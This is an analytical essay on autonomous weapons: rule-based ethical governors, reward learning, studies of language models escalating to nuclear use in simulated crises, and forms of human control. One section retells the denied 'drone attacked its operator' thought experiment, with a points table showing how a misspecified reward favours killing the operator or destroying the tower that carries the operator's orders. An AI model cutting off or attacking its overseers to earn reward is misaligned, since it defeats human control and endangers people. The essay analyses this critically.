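| Keep to the assigned area | Prohibition | The target is more than 50 metres from the road |
| Spare people who are out of the fight | Prohibition | The target is wounded or surrendering |
| Protect the mosque | Prohibition | The mosque is within the weapon's danger area |
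| Stop bomb-laying | Obligation | The target is planting explosives |

The camera software again gives a probability of 0.8 that the three diggers are planting a bomb. If the company has set the threshold for identification at 0.9, the robot can't fire. Arkin and colleagues suggest that a robot in this position should try to reduce the uncertainty instead of "shooting first and asking questions later". It could move to where the camera can see into the hole, or switch on a light, as a careful soldier probably would.

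Once the software's probability of 0.8 passes the 0.75 threshold, the rest of the procedure treats "the target is planting explosives" as true. No prohibition applies, the obligation does, and the governor moves on to proportionality, where it counts three combatants and no civilians. Since the prototype permits any attack without civilian harm, however unimportant the target, the robot fires. But there is still a one-in-five chance that all three are farmers. The published algorithm uses the probability only once, to compare it with the threshold. A programmer could carry the probability through to the last step, but someone would then have to set a ceiling on expected deaths, as Thurnher proposed.

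If the burst wounds one of the diggers, the second prohibition blocks another shot, and Arkin's algorithm has the robot ask friendly forces to take him prisoner. Explicit rules are most useful here, because the instruction to the Apache pilot broke a rule that is easy to write down, and software feels no anger at a man who was planting a bomb. But the software must still detect that he is wounded, which can be difficult from a distance.

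### When to fire

The governor checks its rules again every time the control program proposes a shot, so it can withdraw permission as soon as the situation changes. But it cannot choose a later shot over an earlier one. Once every condition holds, the algorithm ends in an attack, even if the diggers are about to walk out onto an empty track where soldiers could capture them alive.

Programmers could add rules about delay, such as one that forbids firing at anybody who poses no danger to anyone in the next ten minutes. In the road case, this rule would block the shot and leave the bomb to the engineers.

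Warnings need a sequence of rules. The robot might first switch on its light, then use a loudspeaker, then fire a warning shot, and only then aim at someone. It would have to record which steps it had completed, wait after each one, and check how people responded. Software can easily follow such a list, but it is harder to write rules for interpreting people's responses. When the light comes on, a bomb-layer will probably run, and so will a farmer who has heard what happens to people who dig at night. If the rules treat running as hostile, the robot may kill the farmer. If they treat it as harmless, any bomb-layer can escape by running, which may be acceptable if engineers are on their way.

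A graduated sequence also needs an exception for emergencies, so that a robot doesn't have to play a recorded message while a gunman fires on a checkpoint. The exception would probably apply when an attack is "imminent", but lawyers have long argued over what that word means.

### Where to fire

A robot that knows its position can keep to one side of a river more reliably than a tired patrol can. But staying within a boundary isn't enough, since the cemetery in the simulation was inside the kill zone.

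Protected places have to be on the map, and maps go out of date. If a doctor moved his clinic into an ordinary house last week, the robot would treat the clinic as a house until someone corrected the map or the robot recognised the patients as patients.

The prototype handles distance sensibly in one respect. Besides checking how near the target is to a hospital, it calculates the area each weapon would damage from each release point and rejects any release that would damage the hospital. It could therefore allow machine-gun fire at a spot where it would not allow a bomb.

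Restrictions that change from day to day are harder to write as rules. Arkin's design keeps the laws of war in a long-term memory, which people can change only with two-person authorisation, and the rules for each mission in a short-term memory that commanders can replace. This works as long as the new rules reach the robot. A robot that has lost its radio link, as in the example of the elders' talks, still has its old permission to fire.

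One remedy would be to put a time limit on permission to fire. If permission lasted twelve hours and the link failed at eight in the morning, the robot could not fire after eight in the evening, whether or not news of the talks had reached it. This rule is simple and would protect the villagers if the link stayed down, but it would also let insurgents disarm the robot by jamming the link until the permission expired.

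### How to fire, and what a target is worth

In a second simulated scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The researchers gave its weapons invented characteristics, including these:

| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Radius of danger to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
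| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The governor starts with the most effective weapon. It tries different release points, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest estimated harm. If that harm is still too great for the target's importance, it moves on to a less effective weapon. Here it finds a release point for the GBU-12 that damages neither building, though the people in the taxi may die. It classifies this as low civilian harm and approves the attack.

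The governor stops searching once it finds an acceptable weapon, so it never checks whether the missiles might spare the taxi. The drone carries four Hellfires. If their chances of success were independent, firing all four would have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, chance of destroying the convoy, and the danger radius around each one would be a hundredth of the bomb's. Whether raising the chance from 59% to 90% justifies killing the people in the taxi depends on how much the convoy matters. Arkin and colleagues base their approach on the philosopher Michael Walzer's *principle of double intention*, which requires an attacker to avoid intending civilian deaths and to actively reduce them. By that standard, the search probably stops too early.

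To decide how much harm is acceptable, the prototype uses a score for "military necessity" that a person sets:

| Military necessity | Most civilian harm permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The researchers called these values purely hypothetical. Still, "high" is the top category, so the rules set no limit on civilian harm for a target with a score of 5. Someone would also have to define how many deaths count as "low".

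The roboticist Noel Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage, which software can help a lot with. The hard problem is deciding whether the attack is worth making. Sharkey thinks no sensor or program can solve it, because there is no agreed way of measuring military advantage against civilian deaths. Arkin's design leaves the hard problem largely to the person who enters the score.

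That score depends on the enemy's intentions and the army's own plans, which better cameras would not show. Three trucks on a road look the same whether their fighters are going home or preparing to storm a district office at dawn. Even if the army knew who was in the trucks, destroying them would gain it little if it was about to leave the valley. Shooting the bomb-layers by the roadside achieves a lot if nobody else can find the bomb, but much less if engineers are coming at daybreak.

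A commander could supply the score in advance and update it, as commanders already do when they rank targets. There could also be a separate rule for the engineers, such as "if engineers can clear the road before the next patrol, call them and hold fire". This rule would get the road case right because somebody had already thought about the case and found a good answer that doesn't involve the gun.

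### Conflicting rules, vague words and false inputs

Rules of this sort can fail in three separate ways, and a repair for one does little for the others.

Rules that only prohibit firing can't conflict, because a robot that holds its fire obeys all of them. A conflict can arise when another rule requires the robot to fire. For example, if insurgents beside a shrine are shooting at villagers, one rule may require the robot to defend the villagers while another forbids firing near the shrine. Arkin's governor puts prohibitions ahead of obligations, so the robot would hold its fire and the villagers might die. The company could write an exception for attacks on civilians, but each exception can clash with other rules, and a long list of them would be hard for any operator to follow.

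Terms like "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions are hard to encode. A programmer can replace "excessive" with a number, and the software will apply it exactly. Lawyers would still disagree about whether the number was right, and more code would not settle that. Arkin's remark that the rules are often explicit is fair for the rules on hospitals and prisoners, but much less so for rules that use these terms.

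A rule may fail because its inputs are false, even if every logical step is correct. If a rule forbids firing when a child is present but the software detects only 90% of children, the rule fails to protect one child in ten. Similarly, a rule against shooting farmers would not have prevented the misidentifications that CNA studied in Afghanistan. Sharkey has long argued that robots can't reliably tell fighters from civilians. Arkin mainly answers that the governor withholds fire when certainty is too low. That helps if the software's certainty estimates are realistic, but not if it assigns a 95% probability to a sickle being a rifle.

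### Refusing an order

Arkin and colleagues say that a robot should refuse an unethical order, just as soldiers have to obey only lawful ones. In their design, the robot refuses when the governor blocks it from firing. To override the block, two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, would each have to send a coded authorisation. The advisor would first list every rule they were about to break, and would then report the override to American military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues also suggest that it may be wiser to have no such override, so that the system can err only by not firing. A single operator can stop the robot without giving a reason.

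The published logic for these overrides has a flaw, at least if programmers took it literally. An override reverses the governor's current setting, whether that is "fire" or "don't fire". Suppose the setting is "fire", and the operator sees a child and uses the override, so the robot holds its fire. A second later the camera software also detects the child, and the governor's setting changes to "don't fire". If the override is still on, it now reverses that setting to "fire". The requirement for two people would presumably prevent this, but a separate stop command that always takes priority would be safer.

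Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, propose "robot rules of engagement" for future machines that would refuse a wider range of orders. Several independent systems would each make one check, such as verifying the target or reassessing proportionality. The machine would reject unlawful orders and lawful ones that resulted from human error. Grimal and Pollard point out that countries disagree even about when human soldiers may disobey. An American soldier may refuse only a clearly unlawful order, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. A machine's rules for refusal would therefore differ from army to army.

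Grimal and Pollard also want the machine to detect orders that stem from "flaws" such as revenge or self-preservation. This seems a poor test, because a platoon that calls for fire while insurgents are overrunning it is acting from self-preservation, and its order may be lawful and necessary.

They compare a machine that can refuse orders to the anti-stall system that corrects an airline pilot's mistakes, though they acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning system led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max. In each of two fatal crashes, false readings from one sensor made that system repeatedly push the nose down. A weapon that wrongly refuses to fire is usually less dangerous than an aircraft that wrongly dives, but it could endanger a platoon that needs its support, and a weapon that could reject an order to stop firing would endanger everyone.

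### Adding rules to learned perception

Current software recognises objects with neural networks, which learn from examples, so a modern governor would have to apply its rules to the output of a network. Researchers call such combinations *neuro-symbolic*. Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, expect them to make threat detection more accurate and military decisions easier to explain. In simplified form, their general equation is

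output = *g*(network's result, rule)

where *g* is whatever function combines the two. Hagos and Rawat note that *g* can take many forms, and in a weapon the form matters a great deal. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.99 in favour of firing, and the rule about the mosque gives 0, meaning "forbidden". If *g* multiplies them, the result is 0 and the weapon can't fire. If *g* is instead an average that gives the network 80% of the weight, the result is about 0.79, which would pass a threshold of 0.75. The rule in the second system is only a piece of advice, yet a manufacturer could accurately describe both systems as combining rules with learning.

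Learned perception also weakens one of Arkin's replies to his critics. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the operator of a machine that learns can't predict what it will do, so holding the operator responsible would be unjust, and possibly nobody else is responsible either. He called this the *responsibility gap*. Arkin and colleagues reply that their governor uses only written rules, which people can inspect. They add that people could also inspect the adaptor's changes to those rules, and that the operator would learn of the changes before the next mission.

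This is a good answer for the governor, but the statement "the target is planting explosives" would now come from a neural network with many millions of learned values, which nobody can read the way they can read the rules. The operator could inspect all four rules for the road and still not know why the software mistook a hoe for a detonator. Matthias's objection therefore applies to the part of the system that supplies the governor's facts.

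### Whether rules can express a purpose

In Arkin's design, the wider campaign can affect a decision through the identification threshold, the military necessity score and the obligations to fire. A commander who knows that any shooting near a village would do damage could raise the threshold, as in the earlier calculation, or withdraw the obligation to fire during the talks. These controls are useful, but a person has to understand the campaign and translate it into settings beforehand, and the robot then applies those settings without any record of their purpose.

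A programmer could also write the purpose itself as a rule: "fire only if this will make villagers more willing to deal with the government". This rule is as logically valid as the one about the mosque, but the software cannot determine whether its condition is true. The governor would therefore either always block the shot or rely on somebody's guess.

Obligations are especially poor at conveying a commander's purpose. The rule "Engage anyone planting explosives" is meant to keep a road safe, and following it probably serves that aim most of the time. When it doesn't, a soldier can decide not to shoot, but Arkin's robot has to fire unless a prohibition applies. Replacing obligations with requests for human permission would avoid this problem, but it would require a radio link and someone available to answer.

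Rules are much better at excluding errors that people already know about. A governor that reliably protected hospitals and wounded prisoners would be worth having, since soldiers sometimes break even the rules that protect them. The list of rules would have to grow to cover other errors. After a year beside the road, the company's robot might have a rule for irrigation season, another for talks between elders and a third for funeral processions outside the cemetery, most of them added after something went wrong.

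## Training systems to decide as a commander would

Most of the rules the company kept adding to its robot's list dealt with mistakes somebody had already seen. Researchers who want a machine to cope with situations nobody has listed usually turn to machine learning, because people can often recognise a good decision without being able to write down the rule behind it. A colonel might watch fifty night videos and answer "fire", "wait" or "send engineers" to each, yet struggle to explain the choices. Software could learn to give the same answers without that explanation.

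### Examples, feedback and rewards

Software learns from examples by adjusting its internal values until it gives a high probability to the choices an expert made. But the expert's choice often depends on information the software doesn't have. Suppose the camera shows much the same picture on two nights, and the colonel fires on the first but holds fire on the second because the village elders are in talks. Software trained only on the pictures will give the two choices about equal probability. It may also learn an accidental pattern. If a cautious lieutenant had the watch for most of the rainy season, the software may learn to hold fire when it rains.

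With *feedback*, people compare pairs of decisions, and the software learns a score *R* that predicts which one they will prefer. A common formula is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))

If sending engineers scores 2 and firing scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the engineers 73% of the time. Developers then train the software to make choices that score highly. They also train many chatbots with this method, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its weakness is that people can only judge what they are shown. An officer watching a short clip may prefer the shot that stops the digging, but the clip won't show the dead man's brother joining the insurgents months later.

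With a *reward*, a programmer writes a rule for scoring actions, and the software tries many actions and repeats the ones that score well. It may find better methods than any expert would have shown it. But trial and error can take many thousands of attempts, so the training would have to happen in a simulation. Somebody would have to decide how the simulated villagers react to a killing, and the software would learn that person's guesses about *r* and *S*. The reward would also have to include everything the commander cares about.

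### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a badly chosen reward is about a simulation that never took place. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone trained to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. An operator had the final say on each attack. Hamilton said the drone was rewarded for destroying sites, so it attacked the operator who kept forbidding it to destroy them. In his account, when the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

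The Air Force denied having run any such simulation, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), and Hamilton said he had misspoken. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes a correction from the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, which called the story a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. The story clearly illustrates *reward misspecification*, in which a reward leaves out something its designer cares about, but it is not evidence of what a real drone has done.

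Suppose, for example, that the drone finds ten sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them.

| What the drone does | Points for sites only | With a 50-point penalty for killing the operator | With the penalty, and points only for approved sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, then attacks every site | 100 | 50 | −50 |
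| Destroys the tower, then attacks every site | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The penalty makes obeying the operator score higher than killing him, but destroying the tower now scores highest. The author wanted obedience, which the first two rewards don't include. The third does, because a drone that cuts the link can no longer earn anything. Even this version could go wrong if the drone also chose which images to send, since it would score more by sending the ones that made a site look dangerous.

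For the story to be true, the simulation must also have let the drone attack its operator and the tower, and the drone must have tried this often enough to learn that it increased its reward. Software trained only on missile sites would have had no chance to learn this.

In a counterinsurgency, the omissions would probably be less dramatic. A reward for every bomb-layer stopped would repeat the mistake of the body count in Vietnam. Subtracting points for civilian deaths would help, but the computer can only subtract deaths that somebody reports, so the reward would favour shooting where no clinic or journalist was nearby. A penalty for losing the village's cooperation would be closer to what the commander wants, but that loss would usually appear too late to trace to one shot. Testers would catch some of these problems if they thought to look for them. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous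 Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure."

### Matching an expert's priorities

In many hard decisions, nobody can establish afterwards which choice was right, so there is no obvious result to reward when training a system. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is testing through its In the Moment programme whether algorithms can instead match the priorities of chosen experts. The programme mainly studies medical triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once.

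Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) built such a test from military triage scenarios in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They used earlier research and interviews with triage experts to choose attributes that affect how people decide and whom they trust. Each scenario has some background, a question and several answers, each labeled as high or low in some attribute. The software receives a target, such as high risk aversion, and is correct if it picks the answer with that label.

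*ALIGN* (2025) lists six attributes: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to care for current patients, moral desert (treating people according to what they deserve) and utilitarianism. In one example, a thief has worse injuries than another patient. Software with no target attribute therefore treats the thief first, while a medic who cares a lot about moral desert might not.

Researchers can set these priorities through written instructions, without retraining the model, so a new commander could change them in an afternoon. For high risk aversion, for example, *DecisionFlow* (2025) instructs the model to minimise uncertainty. But a correct answer shows only that the software can act on a stated priority in a scenario designed to test it. The scenarios mostly test one attribute at a time, while real decisions often involve several that conflict.

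By October 2025 the programme's research had extended to health insurance (*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, 2025). The programme seems to have no public results on decisions to shoot, which differ greatly from triage because a medic is trying to help everyone involved. At the roadside, high risk aversion could mean holding fire to avoid killing farmers, or firing to avoid losing the patrol. The commander would have to specify whose risk mattered and how much, which again raises the problem of choosing *B*, *C* and *S*.

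### Scoring how hard a mission is

A second DARPA programme, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), seeks ways to measure how ethically difficult a situation is for an autonomous system. Without such a measure, evaluators could rate a system that made no errors in an empty desert as highly as one that made none in a crowded market.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that fits the aim of training systems to decide as a commander would. It breaks down five principles for military AI (it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into 135 things that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. DARPA funded the work, though the paper doesn't name the programme.

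Each of these tests has a difficulty between 0 and 100. For vehicle detection tests, the difficulty depends on the time of day, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude. The program rates each factor and uses the lowest rating for the whole test, so a drone flying very high in clear air gets credit only for an easy test.

A drone that passes a test earns a score roughly equal to its difficulty. The program combines several tests by taking the lowest score among those the drone *passed*, and separately reports the share it passed as "confidence". Suppose three tests have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80:

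| Result | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all three | 30 | 100% |
| Fails only the easiest | 50 | 67% |

The drone's score rises because it failed the easiest test. Diller and colleagues acknowledge this and report both numbers, but a buyer who looked only at the score would choose the worse drone.

Much of this "ethical difficulty" is difficulty in seeing. Fog makes a truck harder to find, but it doesn't make it harder to decide whether destroying the truck justifies endangering a family. Diller and colleagues' trial came closer to testing that decision by also varying how many civilians were in the area and how near they were. A simulated quadcopter searched for targets such as a mobile radar in 215 different set-ups. It was good at classifying civilians, enemies and objects, and it usually completed its mission. But it did badly at holding back from marking targets near civilians,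 even in easy set-ups, and they concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

This finding is useful because it separates recognising a civilian from taking that civilian into account. It is not very surprising, though, since the paper's conditions for engaging a target all concern how sure the drone is of what it has found, and none concerns bystanders. The designers cared about bystanders but had left them out of the conditions, and in this case the test revealed the omission because somebody had thought to include them in it.

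The method takes a lot of expert labour, and a simulation can't show whether a physical kill switch works. A commander might still use a low score to decide where not to send a machine, but a high score would be harder to interpret. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on language models in military decisions, calls benchmarks necessary but insufficient because they can't fully predict how a system will behave in real conditions.

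### Language models in simulated wars

A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text and then, usually, from people's feedback. In a conflict, it may therefore show tendencies that nobody chose. Researchers have looked for such tendencies in simulated crises between states.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, make military and foreign-policy decisions for invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United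 States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

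At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four open-ended games but won six of the eight with a deadline. Its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond threatening a strategic strike. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made it restrained by default, and that it abandoned this restraint when it faced certain defeat. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If Payne is right, a robot that seemed cautious on quiet nights might behave differently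 when told that a patrol would arrive in ten minutes.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. The scoring may matter even more, because each turn the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models' refusal to concede may therefore partly reflect the rules of the game, just as the imaginary drone's attack on the tower followed from its reward.

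No one seems to have directly replicated Payne's tournament, but two studies from August 2026 tested related questions on a larger scale. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each, for a total of 380,560 responses. In crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they chose to threaten their use much more often, in up to 22% of responses for one model. These models look far more restrained than those in Payne's games, but the formats differ too much for a fair comparison, since each prompt in the benchmark was a single multiple-choice question with no opponent or score.

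The models' answers often changed between runs, which is the more worrying result for anyone who wants a machine to follow an intent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% of the prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency wasn't a sign of restraint. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more consistent.

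The options also didn't include asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of crisis prompts, models picked it 19% of the time, often to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. The robot in the roadside calculation likewise chose badly until it had the option of sending engineers.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to decide whether a country with nuclear weapons should destroy one that couldn't retaliate. He instructed the models to win and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times in each combination of three scenarios and four languages. When victory was certain without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose to strike in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. Most of the other models chose to strike nearly every time in every language.

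The launch rate also depended on instructions about language, which had nothing to do with the war. Given the English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of runs, rising to 93% when it was told to write its analysis in English and falling to 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. In the original English runs, it launched once in the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral terms and 11 times in the other 17. So the model sometimes raised moral concerns that the prompt had omitted, but this varied with the language and from run to run. A commander couldn't rely on that, though the prompt was deliberately amoral and winning always favoured a launch.

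*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with human participants in simulations and found that both escalated, choosing more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

None of these studies tested whether a model would decide to fire on someone in a village. A model that threatens a rival state too readily might be careful about shooting farmers, or the reverse. Jensen and colleagues found that models' tendencies in nuclear crises didn't carry over even to arms control. The sensitivity to wording is more likely to matter for a robot, because two lieutenants could describe the same ditch differently and get different decisions.

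An armed robot would also have to stay within its authorised limits when nobody is watching, and an advanced model might not. Payne's games and the two studies from August 2026 can't show whether a model would, because they let it choose only from permitted actions.

### What a match with past choices would prove

Suppose the company trains its robot on a colonel's past decisions, and the robot then makes the same decision as he does on 90 of 100 new nights. If 90 of those nights were easy, because nobody was near the road or someone was plainly shooting at the robot, it could have matched him on every easy night and missed all ten hard ones. Its agreement with him on the hard nights should therefore be scored separately.

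Experts also disagree. If the robot matches one colonel on 90 of the 100 nights, and a second colonel would have agreed with the first on 70, the robot must agree with the second on between 60 and 80. A high match with one expert can therefore mean a poor match with another, equally competent expert. Training on both colonels' choices wouldn't settle which of them to follow. If seven officers out of ten prefer to send engineers and three prefer to fire, software that picks the most popular answer will always send engineers, even if the three had a good reason to fire in one particular valley.

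Disagreement among officers can still be useful, because In the Moment's approach at least makes someone choose whose priorities the software should match. Officers could also compare their answers before a mission to find out whether they disagree about the facts, such as how many diggers are insurgents, or about how much a village's trust matters.

An expert's choices are often the wrong thing to copy on questions of fact. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) notes that researchers have known since at least 1954 that even very simple algorithms often predict better than experts. If engineers search the roadside every morning, their findings are a better guide to *p* than the colonel's guesses were, although finding a bomb doesn't prove who put it there. No search reveals the correct value of *S*, so the best available guide to it may be the judgement of someone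 who knows the district.

But that judgement gets out of date. Browne and Bailey note that a vision system trained mostly on desert terrain may struggle in the jungle, and that a system fit for use when fielded can become unfit later. A village can change more than its terrain does. If the farmers rearrange their turns for water, or a clan that used to help the insurgents makes peace with the governor, the colonel would probably decide differently the next night. The robot would keep making the choices he made last year, and it would still score 90% when tested against last year's records.

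## Human control and responsibility for each attack

A robot that copies last year's choices would do less harm if someone who knew what had changed in the village could stop it from firing. This is the usual argument for keeping people in control of weapons. The protection human control gives depends mostly on what that person knows and when they can step in.

### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

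A person can approve each attack, watch the weapon and veto attacks, or set the weapon's limits and then let it operate on its own. Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) uses the common names for these arrangements, in which the person is *in the loop*, *on the loop* or *out of the loop*. The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous only in the last two.

| | Approve each attack | Watch and veto | Set limits, then release |
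|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | Who the target is, who is nearby and what else the force could do | The same, plus what the software is about to do | How often the software errs in such places, and what may change before the weapon returns |
| Time needed | Long enough to check, while the weapon waits | Whatever the software allows | Hours or days beforehand, none during the attack |
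| If the radio link fails | The weapon holds its fire | The weapon follows the commander's earlier instruction to stop or carry on | The weapon carries on, and nobody can recall it |
| One person, many weapons | Requests queue up | Some attacks go ahead unchecked | One mistake in the limits affects every weapon |

The main difference between approval and a veto is that, if the person does nothing, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while one that the person can only veto attacks. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, which Miller quotes, forbids a semi-autonomous weapon to pick new targets after losing its communications link. Miller thinks commanders may need to decide beforehand whether a supervised weapon should stop if it loses its link. If jamming could cut the link and the weapon can't be given that instruction in advance, commanders should plan as though nobody will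 be supervising it.

The difference between requiring approval and allowing a veto also matters when one soldier oversees many weapons. Suppose ten robots each send two alerts an hour, and a careful check takes five minutes. The checks would take 100 minutes of work every hour. If each alert is a request for approval, the queue grows and the robots wait, perhaps while insurgents plant bombs. If each robot instead fires unless the soldier vetoes the shot within 30 seconds, no queue forms, but the soldier has no time for a careful check. If the alerts arrive at random, another one will come in during about 15% of those 30-second periods.

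Armies have used some weapons for decades without controlling them after release. The ICRC objects that people who release such a weapon without knowing its exact target aren't applying their intent to each attack. Heller replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within its range, and that soldiers have long fired barrages at areas instead of particular people. This is a good reply for submarines, because few civilians are underwater and a commander who picks the right area has already made most of the important decisions.

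### The three forms of control at the roadside

Requiring human approval works fairly well in the roadside case. The soldier at the post gets an alert a little after one in the morning, and the patrol isn't due until first light, so the soldier has time to wake the interpreter and ask about the farmers' turns for water. The diggers may leave before the interpreter finds out, but the soldier will still know where to send the engineers. If the link fails, the robot holds its fire, and the company at least knows it has lost sight of the road and should keep the patrol back.

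A 30-second veto gives the soldier half a minute to look up, understand the picture and stop the shot. That is too little time to find out whose turn it is for the water, so the soldier has to rely on the picture, which fits both explanations. A longer countdown would help, but it would give up much of the speed that makes a veto attractive to an army.

If the company relies on limits alone, its commander makes the decision before dusk. The commander needs to know how often the software mistakes ditch-clearing for bomb-laying on roads like this one, whether any farmers have water tonight, and whether something like the elders' talks might begin before dawn. A commander who doesn't know these things could still release the robot to watch and report, but shouldn't let it fire.

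### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and many governments want people to keep *meaningful human control* over weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, because that person may only press a button when a light comes on. They propose two conditions for meaningful control, based on a philosophical theory of what makes people responsible for their everyday actions.

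*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. *Tracing* requires that the system's actions always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. A merely causal role may not be enough for meaningful control. Someone who doesn't understand what the machine can do, or can't respond properly in the circumstances, may not have that control.

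A system can meet one condition and fail the other. If the robot keeps shooting bomb-layers after the elders' talks begin, it fails tracking even if everyone knows who released it, because it doesn't respond to the government's reason for holding fire. If it spares the farmers but nobody in the chain of command understood what it could do, it may track the right reasons and still fail tracing.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, so an autonomous weapon could in principle meet both. A weapon that needs approval could fail both if the soldier accepts every suggestion without understanding the software. Tracking is close to what commanders mean by following their intent, and it has the same difficulty with levels of command. The company commander may have reasons to take a shot that the governor has reasons to oppose, and the condition doesn't specify whose reasons the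 robot should track.

United States policy is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the United States prefers to "meaningful human control". According to Miller, its delegates told United Nations talks that the latter term is ambiguous, and that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

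That aim resembles tracking, but the American phrase itself covers only people's opportunity to exercise judgement. It leaves out whether the machine responds to that judgement and whether anyone can answer for the result, though other parts of the directive deal with some of this. "Appropriate" is also at least as vague as "meaningful". It could sensibly mean approving each shot in a village but making only a single decision at sea, but an army could also use it to defend almost any arrangement. Diplomats have argued for years about whether either standard should be law.

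Miller tries to define meaningful human control more precisely by tying it to a commander's existing duties. Commanders would have to be able to understand what a weapon can do and explain it to their forces, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate if it does something unexpected. These requirements are easier to check than tracking, but a robot could still shoot during the talks even if its commander met all of them.

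### An order that nobody meant as an order to fire

American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. One was a British Tornado and the other was a US Navy jet that the software had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this happened despite human supervision.

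A Patriot in semi-automatic mode launches only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it launches unless a person stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, which is much less crowded than the lower sky where Patriot operates.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby. But they left the system in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. In automatic mode, however, a launcher would fire once it was ready, and one did. Its missile searched for the false target and found the Navy jet. Nobody had decided to fire, even though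 the launch followed an officer's order.

Hawley mainly blames the Army for trusting the automatic mode too much after the 1991 Gulf War and then cutting its crews' training and experience. He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He also doubts that training can solve the problem, because people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly. General Michael Vane, who later asked for an assessment, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, he worried about an "unwarranted trust in automation".

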